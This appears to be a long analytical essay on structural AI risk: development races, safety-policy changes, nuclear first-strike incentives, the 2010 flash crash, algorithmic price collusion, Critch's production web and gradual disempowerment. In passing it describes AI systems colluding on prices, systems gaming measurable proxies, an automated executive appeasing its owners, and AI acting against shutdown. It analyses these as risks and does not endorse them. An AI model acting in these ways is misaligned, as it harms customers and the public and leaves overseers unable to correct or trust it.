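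Self-interest can still produce restraint if each firm's choice affects what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when this danger is small, but when it is large, the leader has reason to pause until safety knowledge catches up, because continuing would risk its own future profits. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

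Fudenberg and Koh find that firms find restraint harder when they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks its promise can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to conflict with the 2013 model's finding that ignorance is safest, probably because the teams in that model choose only once. They can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can also use it to detect and respond to a broken promise.

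In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies working from AI that automates machine learning engineering towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures describe a scenario. Gan reports that the model cannot reproduce its assumed racing speed if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent.

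There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately, but they raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

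Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but the evidence was weaker because the basic effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Another experiment would need to confirm both patterns, since the researchers looked for them only after the original predictions failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people compete when one player's risk could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

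### How much depends on winning and on safety being costly

All of this assumes that coming first is worth a great deal. If the runner-up could sell nearly as good a product a few months later, enmity in the 2013 model would be low and the leader could be careful without losing much. In Gan's results, removing the prize for finishing first, before changing anything else, closes over 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of it when that risk is 25 per cent. Removing the prize has a smaller effect if each company has already been made to count the full danger its speed creates. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk case.

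Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Gan finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so publication would have less effect. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may even delay too long, because they can learn from rivals' experiments without paying for them.

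However, leaders need only believe that winning is decisive for a race to occur. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world", and Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who think this will treat second place as a disaster, even if they would be comfortable there.

The models also treat safety purely as a cost, which it isn't in many markets. Customers may pay more for a reliable product, and courts can make companies pay for harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives both as reasons why competition does not always reduce safety. A bank choosing software to approve payments would probably reject a product that often sent money to the wrong account, so a developer that fixed this would have an advantage over its competitors.

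That works for failures that customers can notice and expect to be harmed by. It works much less well for a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. No customer gains much by paying extra to protect the whole world, and a bankrupt or destroyed company cannot pay compensation. So competition can make everyday products more reliable while developers neglect precautions against catastrophe. The race models apply only to precautions that still leave a developer at a net disadvantage after counting the customers they attract and the lawsuits they prevent.

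### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Developers have begun to account for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

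OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards in the affected area, such as biological weapons, only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they were. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), repeats most of these conditions.

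The clause does not show that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. OpenAI could not use the clause to become the least careful developer, because it has promised to remain more protective than the rival. But the least careful developer's safeguards would set the lower limit for OpenAI's. The condition about overall risk may not prevent a gradual decline, since several companies could each judge their own contribution too small to matter.

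Anthropic went further in 2026 by removing a commitment. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge and replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses.

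Anthropic's stated reason closely matches the race models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 of the policy still provides for risk reports and external review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which version 3.4 retained in July.

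The models only partly support Anthropic's argument. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces total risk much less than a rule binding everyone would, but it still reduces it, because rivals slow down somewhat too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to respond to a believable commitment by slowing down. Anthropic also argues that a company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model cannot test this, because it holds each company's safety effort fixed.

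Governments use similar reasoning. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race with China. The phrase doesn't specify which safeguards count as unnecessary, so it is better evidence of a motive than of any particular loss of protection. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States may be responding to a race that its own rhetoric helps to create.

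In these statements, companies and officials give rivals as a reason for loosening safeguards. It is harder to tell whether rivals are the real cause, because a company that simply wanted to sell more could offer the same explanation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. On 29 September six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model. The audits could still lower the risk.

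### Why a state might strike first

A nuclear crisis creates a different problem, because the danger comes from waiting. Suppose a government believes it would lose an amount a by striking first, mainly because some enemy weapons would survive and hit back, and a larger amount b by being struck first. If it waits and the other side attacks with probability p, its expected loss is p × b. On these assumptions, it strikes when p × b is greater than a, which means when p is greater than a/b.

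If a is 60 and b is 100, the government strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. AI could help it find the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers in satellite images and sonar recordings. A first strike would then destroy more of those weapons, so retaliation would do less damage. Faster decision aids could have the same effect by helping commanders hit a launcher before it moves. If a falls to 20 while b stays at 100, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. A government that put the chance of attack at 30 per cent would now strike instead of waiting.

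Each government's fear can then increase the other's. Each knows that the other has become quicker to strike, which is a reason to raise its own estimate of p. Both may end up above their thresholds even if they prefer peace. Faster warfare makes this worse by leaving less time to check whether a warning is false.

AI could also raise a/b by helping a state hide its missiles or shoot down incoming ones, because an attacker would then expect more retaliation or gain less from striking. The effect of AI on the threshold therefore depends on whether it helps attackers find weapons more than it helps defenders protect them.

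Experts disagree about whether AI could enable a state to disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues cite others who think AI could locate hidden forces or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They add that states might become quick to fire in a crisis even if fears of a first strike were unjustified. In the calculation above, a and b represent a government's beliefs, which may be wrong.

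AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states could each believe they are ahead and enter a war expecting to win. An undetected cyberattack might leave one side weaker than it realises. Several governments have promised to keep humans involved in nuclear launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launches, and a weaker state that is falling behind might find the idea attractive.

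A state might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, even if it didn't expect the rival to attack soon. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. However, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might be alarmed enough to do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could worsen the dispute over the island, which already threatens to cause a war.

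Nobody has measured how much AI has changed any government's threshold. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effects of advanced AI on international relations are very hard to predict.

### Where the AI's own goals come in

In the race models, human rivalry reduces safety, and AI could be replaced by any other technology that might go badly wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to biological weapons, citing the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk. An AI race could similarly end in disaster if a developer hastily released a model that terrorists then used to learn how to make a pathogen. That disaster could fit both readings of "no goal-directed AI".

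Most writers on AI races, though, have a different kind of catastrophe in mind. Armstrong and colleagues were concerned with AI whose values might not be compatible with human ones, and Gan explicitly treats the catastrophe as misalignment. Competition can push developers to cut corners whether or not the AI is goal-directed, but the catastrophe these writers describe requires goal-directed AI, at least on the weak reading. On the strict reading it might not, since the AI could resemble the chess network trained to capture pieces.

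In Gan's scenario, the common rule cuts the risk from 75 to 4.1 per cent, so racing's counterfactual share is about 71 percentage points. But the full 75 points would also disappear if no AI could pursue goals its developers did not intend. A forecaster who classifies scenarios by their final step would probably count all 75 points as AI takeover.

Nuclear instability depends much less on goal-directed AI. A program that picks out missile launchers in satellite images can satisfy both readings of "no goal-directed AI". A decision aid that compares the predicted results of several attacks fails the strict reading, but passes the weak one if it serves its government's aims. A government could start a preventive war before the AI it fears exists, because it only has to believe that its rival is about to build it.

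Rendall and colleagues describe one version that needs an AI with goals. Humans might fear that an AI was about to gain an advantage over them, while the AI expected them to shut it down, so both would have a reason to strike first. Wars between states need no such AI, but even a nuclear war might not be an existential catastrophe. AI could therefore make nuclear war much more likely while adding far less to existential risk.

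## Harm from many automated systems interacting

When automated systems interact, harm can build up before anyone has decided to accept the danger. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either movement. This "flash crash" is the clearest real case of programs that each did roughly what their owners wanted but together produced a result no owner wanted.

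### The flash crash of 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint staff report that September, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account at length in *The Flash Crash*. The market was already volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

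At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, but these traders hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

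High-frequency traders then started trading the contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to a passage of the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program counted all 27,000 as trading volume, so the 9 per cent rule would allow it to sell about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times as many as the traders had added to their holdings.

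By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to recover. Some shares kept falling because they had almost no buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:08.

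CME Group, which owns the exchange, questioned how much one seller could explain, noting in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading. That defence is weak if most of the trading was the same contracts changing hands, because what matters to a seller is how many contracts buyers are willing to keep.

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader, accusing him of placing large sell orders he never meant to complete. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, examined the order data millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data, and their simulation shows how a large sell order in an unsettled market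 could cause such a crash without any news. They warn that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the trading programs active that day.

That last limitation matters because some of those programs may have forecast prices and compared options. The fund's program did neither, so it fits both readings of "no goal-directed AI". The high-frequency traders did not need to malfunction or change their aims either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' buying and price movements was the same during the crash as on the three days before it.

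According to the official report, as quoted by the SEC Historical Society, a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the program "does not take prices into account". A program that predicted the effect of its own sales would probably have slowed down, which might have helped, but it would not meet the strict reading.

### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

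Automated systems can also do harm slowly and unnoticed. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in one sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn from experience, on their own, to keep prices high.

They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate says how much profit, now and later, a given price will bring in a given situation. In the basic set-up two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the last price each of them charged. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round the program updates the estimate it has just tested:

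new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If α is 0.15, an old estimate of 100 becomes 103 after a round that points to 120. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. It does this less often over time.

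Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each combination of settings. They measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the profit sellers would make if they competed in a single round, to 100 per cent, the profit they would make acting as one monopoly. The pricing programs averaged 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the settings. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level. The effect weakened as more sellers joined but was still substantial with three or four.

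Retaliation kept prices up. When one program undercut the other, the other cut its prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they could not communicate. To check that the high prices did not come from poor learning, Calvano and colleagues reduced δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, so that later retaliation would matter less. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

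With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of learning to settle down, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues leave open how quickly this could happen in a real market.

These programs are a hard case for the strict reading because training on profit gives them something like a goal. To choose a price, a program compares stored estimates of future profit. This is close to runtime search, although the program never predicts its rival's next move. Once learning is over, however, a programmer could replace the table of estimates with 225 fixed rules of the form "if the last prices were these, charge this". The program would then no longer compare estimates, and prices would stay just as high. The weak reading is easier to apply because each program serves its owner and only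 the customers lose.

In their 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent adjustments. Where a station had a single local rival, margins did not change if only one of the two adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs had to learn to raise margins. Because the researchers inferred adoption and could not inspect the software, their evidence that margins rose is stronger than their evidence of how the software raised them.

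Language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had them set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more. They seemed to do this partly to avoid starting a price war. A model that writes out how a rival might respond before it picks a price is comparing predicted results, so it counts as goal-directed on the strict reading, but customers overpay whether or not it counts.

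Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms, and none of these cases involves one. Research on such group effects is now its own field. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond, distinguishes collusion, conflict between systems with different objectives, and coordination failures between systems with the same objective. Australia's industry department has also funded work on the subject, including *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

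### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes how interacting systems might cause human extinction, a far greater harm than a market crash or expensive petrol. He and Russell later used the same story, the "production web", to illustrate diffusion of responsibility.

One scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

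The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from outside the group. One develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines replace almost all of these companies' human workers, who leave with generous payments.

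People benefit at first, because goods become very cheap. But the companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Courts see no harm to consumers. Even company directors can't tell whether the businesses are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies go on producing until they have used up or destroyed things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

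Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

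In the production web, competition keeps the process moving in the same direction by rewarding whoever produces faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, says it applies when roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Redesigning or closing one company would then achieve little, because another would take over its role. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual systems.

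The process depends on what the agents can do, even if it may not depend on which particular agents are involved. Systems that follow fixed rules could not negotiate novel deals, design better software or defend a factory against people trying to shut it down. These steps need systems that plan, and Critch puts planning into the algorithm at the start, so on the strict reading the story does not count as a risk that needs no goal-directed AI. Other steps need only human decisions, such as companies copying a successful rival or governments relaxing their rules.

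The story also assumes that businesses will adopt whatever is most efficient. One reviewer of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

### Would well-aligned systems let it happen?

The most serious objection concerns the weak reading. In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the companies' owners end up with nothing if the software is working for them. A well-aligned automated chief executive would also automate and trade, he argued, but it would tell the board where things were heading and work to secure oxygen if it were running out. He thought the systems in the story were simply misaligned. Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die, and that these governments are few enough and powerful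 enough to prevent this.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. It may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway because their rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they fail to reach a deal.

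Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want to be a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a highly productive economy so little that companies that did so would fall behind extremely slowly. Critch answered that even companies with humane aims might invest in or copy more ruthless competitors because that was the easiest way to keep their influence. Christiano still did not see why ruthless companies would have an advantage in the first place.

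Critch's reply explains the early drift better than the ending. Directors might well give up some control for speed, but it is hard to believe they would accept suffocation while the machines still followed their instructions. Critch says that alignment has gradually declined by that stage. The production web can therefore satisfy the weak reading at first, but not by the time people die.

Rohin Shah, reviewing the post, thought the story needed failures of both coordination and alignment, and would not be very plausible if either were much less severe. Critch agreed. The counterfactual share of each cause can therefore include the whole scenario.

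### Separate harms that add up

The production web is a single process with a consistent direction, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers harms that start separately and make one another worse. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller AI-caused disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is an abrupt event on a huge scale, typically caused by one misaligned superintelligence.

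Her example, set in 2040, describes several harms, none of which threatens human survival by itself. Faked media have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids and communications. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

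In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because, after years of disinformation, people no longer trust official messages. Faults in automated systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

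This story relies less on goal-directed AI than the production web does. Its surveillance and disinformation systems serve the people who run them, so the story can satisfy the weak reading. Kasirzadeh gives the attacking networks some agency, but conventional malware could also cut off the power. However, someone has to launch the attack, so a forecaster who classifies scenarios by their final trigger might count this one as misuse, even though years of other damage made the attack so destructive.

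Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because supply chains and economies recovered. Her scenario requires failures that also destroy the means of repair, such as a blackout so long that the factories making replacement transformers can't operate.

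She also responds to the criticism that so many interacting causes are too complex to predict. She argues that regulators could monitor each sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Researchers could use simulations to test how the harms interact. Until they do, the scenario is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how much damage society could absorb before it could no longer recover.

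### What would make such a failure irreversible

The flash crash was reversible partly because it damaged prices, and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. Factories and farms carried on as before, so investors still had good reason to buy the shares. The exchange could also stop the programs without causing much harm, though Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the five-second pause or a correction to delayed price reports did more to help the market recover.

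Critch's "flash war" scenario lacks these protections, since a missile strike can't be cancelled the way an exchange cancels trades. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with everything they have. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, human officers decide whether to launch, but they have publicly announced orders to retaliate and they believe the false report. A fixed rule that launches missiles when a sensor passes some threshold would be enough to start the war, so this scenario satisfies both readings.

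Shulman doubted that leaders would hand such a decision to systems too incompetent to foresee the danger. Another commenter replied that leaders might overestimate a system's judgement in war because it had performed well elsewhere. Even if they did, the war would kill everyone only if it were far deadlier than the loss of the targeted cities, and starting from a false alarm would not make it deadlier.

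Slower failures leave more time to respond, but people have to notice them. The German petrol stations' margins rose without any crash to alert regulators, and economists had to reconstruct the change from price records. Even so, overcharging is easy to reverse, because a regulator can ban the software and drivers can still buy petrol. In the production web, shutting down the companies would be just as easy at first, but it would get harder every year as people came to depend on them for food and power and lost the skills and equipment to replace them.

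## The argument that people could gradually lose influence to AI

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI could do most of the work instead, they might keep functioning while what people want mattered less and less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment, a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. They argue that it could become an existential catastrophe even if AI improves in small steps and no AI systems conspire to take power.

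A long version of the paper came out in January 2025, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published a shorter one that July. It is an argument rather than an experiment. Its title states that humanity "faces" this risk, but its abstract concludes only that the process "could" end in permanent disempowerment. By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

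### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, who later questioned Critch's production web, described an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half of the post, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which leads to a slow catastrophe. The second half is closer to the familiar story of AI takeover, because training produces systems that try to expand their own influence.

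Suppose a city wants to be safe and tells an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI might improve patrols, but it might also make crimes harder to report. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) explains how this problem could spread to a whole society. People would hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Eventually, pursuing the stand-ins would no longer achieve those aims, but by then people couldn't take their influence back.

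People also game their targets, but Clarke pointed out that they tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a police system for tracking crime figures. He thought machine learning systems might game their targets unnoticed for longer because they are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that a machine learning system is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing individual officials with AI shouldn't make much difference. But he accepted that a single system replacing an entire institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was.

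Christiano's story assumes that nobody has found a way to make AI pursue what people really want, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on that assumption. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

### Six claims about why institutions serve people

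Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course through deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
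4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can cause or worsen drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and in the extreme case could die out.

The second claim distinguishes explicit alignment, which comes from things people do to steer an institution, from implicit alignment, which comes from the institution's need for people. A bakery's customers steer it explicitly by choosing which bread to buy. Its staff influence it implicitly, because the owner needs them and they would leave if the ovens were dangerous. A bakery with no staff would lose this implicit influence, though it would still have to please its customers.

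*Gradual disempowerment*, an assessment by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defends the first claim with long-run trends. Societies wage wars and pollute, but humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived. That is good evidence that the systems have served people on the whole. It is weaker evidence that they did so because they needed human labour, since technology, law and moral conviction also played a part, and there has never been a large society without human workers to compare against.

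### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP as pay. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how heavily the economy depends on people. Spending gives people explicit influence, because companies make what customers will buy. Pay reflects implicit influence, because companies have to offer workers something in return for their effort. The two figures overlap, since workers spend most of what they earn.

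Companies have reason to replace workers once AI is cheaper and faster, and the race pressure described earlier makes it hard for any one company to hold back. This could start before firms are fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use a chatbot, predicts that people will first compete against teams that combine humans and AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live as well as before or better, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure what they need. For example, companies might trade mainly with one another and outbid people for land and energy.

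A calculation shows how far falling wages alone would move an economy in either direction. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines, and ordinary people own half the capital.

| Situation | Total income | Wages | Ordinary people's income from capital | Ordinary people's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
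| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Labour's share falls to 10 per cent | 100 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| The same, in an economy three times as large | 300 | 30 | 135 | 165 |
| Labour's share falls and people own only a tenth of the capital | 100 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Suppose ordinary people own half the capital in an economy with a total income of 100 units. If labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, their income falls from 80 units to 55, a loss of nearly a third. Bakers and builders still have good reason to want their custom. If automation also triples the size of the economy, ordinary people end up with about twice their original income, despite their smaller share. They do much worse if they own little capital.

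Who owns the rest also matters. If a few rich families do, people still receive all 100 units, and the problem is inequality. People as a whole lose income only if organisations run by AI stop answering to any human owner. For example, a company might reinvest all its profits every year while its shareholders have no practical way to make it pay them.

Governments can change these numbers. If ordinary people receive 55 units and the rich families receive 45, a one-third tax on the rich families' income, paid out to everyone else, would raise ordinary people's total to 70. But ordinary people also need the law to protect their half of the capital. If they lost political control, a government could take away the income from that capital, leaving them with only 10 units of wages. The economic part of the argument therefore depends on ownership and political control at least as much as on wages.

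### Culture

Ideas, stories and customs have always needed people to create them and pass them on. This limits how harmful they can be, because a custom that ruins everyone who follows it tends to die out. People also influence culture by choosing what to read, watch and teach their children.

AI could weaken both limits. It can produce stories and music cheaply, tailor them to one person's tastes and keep someone company at any hour. Software can also write for other software, so an idea could spread widely without any person living by it. Media companies have a reason to use these abilities if doing so holds people's attention. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, media companies begin with increasingly addictive entertainment, which reshapes what people want and develops into persuasion technology that can sway elections.

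Relative disempowerment in culture might be quite pleasant. People would still write songs and perform them for friends, but machines would write most of what people heard, and human taste would have little effect on which ideas spread. In absolute disempowerment, the culture would harm the people living in it. They might give up friendships and families under its influence, or public debate might fill with ideas that no human could follow well enough to challenge.

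This is the least developed of the three cases, because culture has no measure like the wage share to show how much influence people have lost. Addictive entertainment is also much older than AI, and people have often turned against it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend their use, and others to feel that their independence is under threat and resist.

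### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. In democracies, people can also vote a government out. Being needed gives people influence even where elections are a sham, because officials can work slowly, people can evade taxes and soldiers can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to put down protests joined them instead, and the Tsar lost his throne within days. An automated army would not have had the family ties to protesters that can lead soldiers to refuse orders.

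States have their own reasons to replace people with AI. Automated officials could be cheaper and more consistent, and automated forces might beat an enemy that had to wait for human decisions. As companies came to rely less on workers, tax revenue would also shift from wages to capital. In the example above, a government that taxed all income at 30 per cent would initially collect 18 units from wages and 12 from capital. Once labour's share had fallen to 10 per cent, it would collect 3 from wages and 27 from capital. The government would then have much more reason than before to fear unhappy owners, and much less to fear unhappy workers.

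Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources rather than taxes on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar comparison. If machines provide most of a country's income, its rulers gain less from educating people and keeping them healthy, just as some rulers of oil states can neglect their citizens and stay rich.

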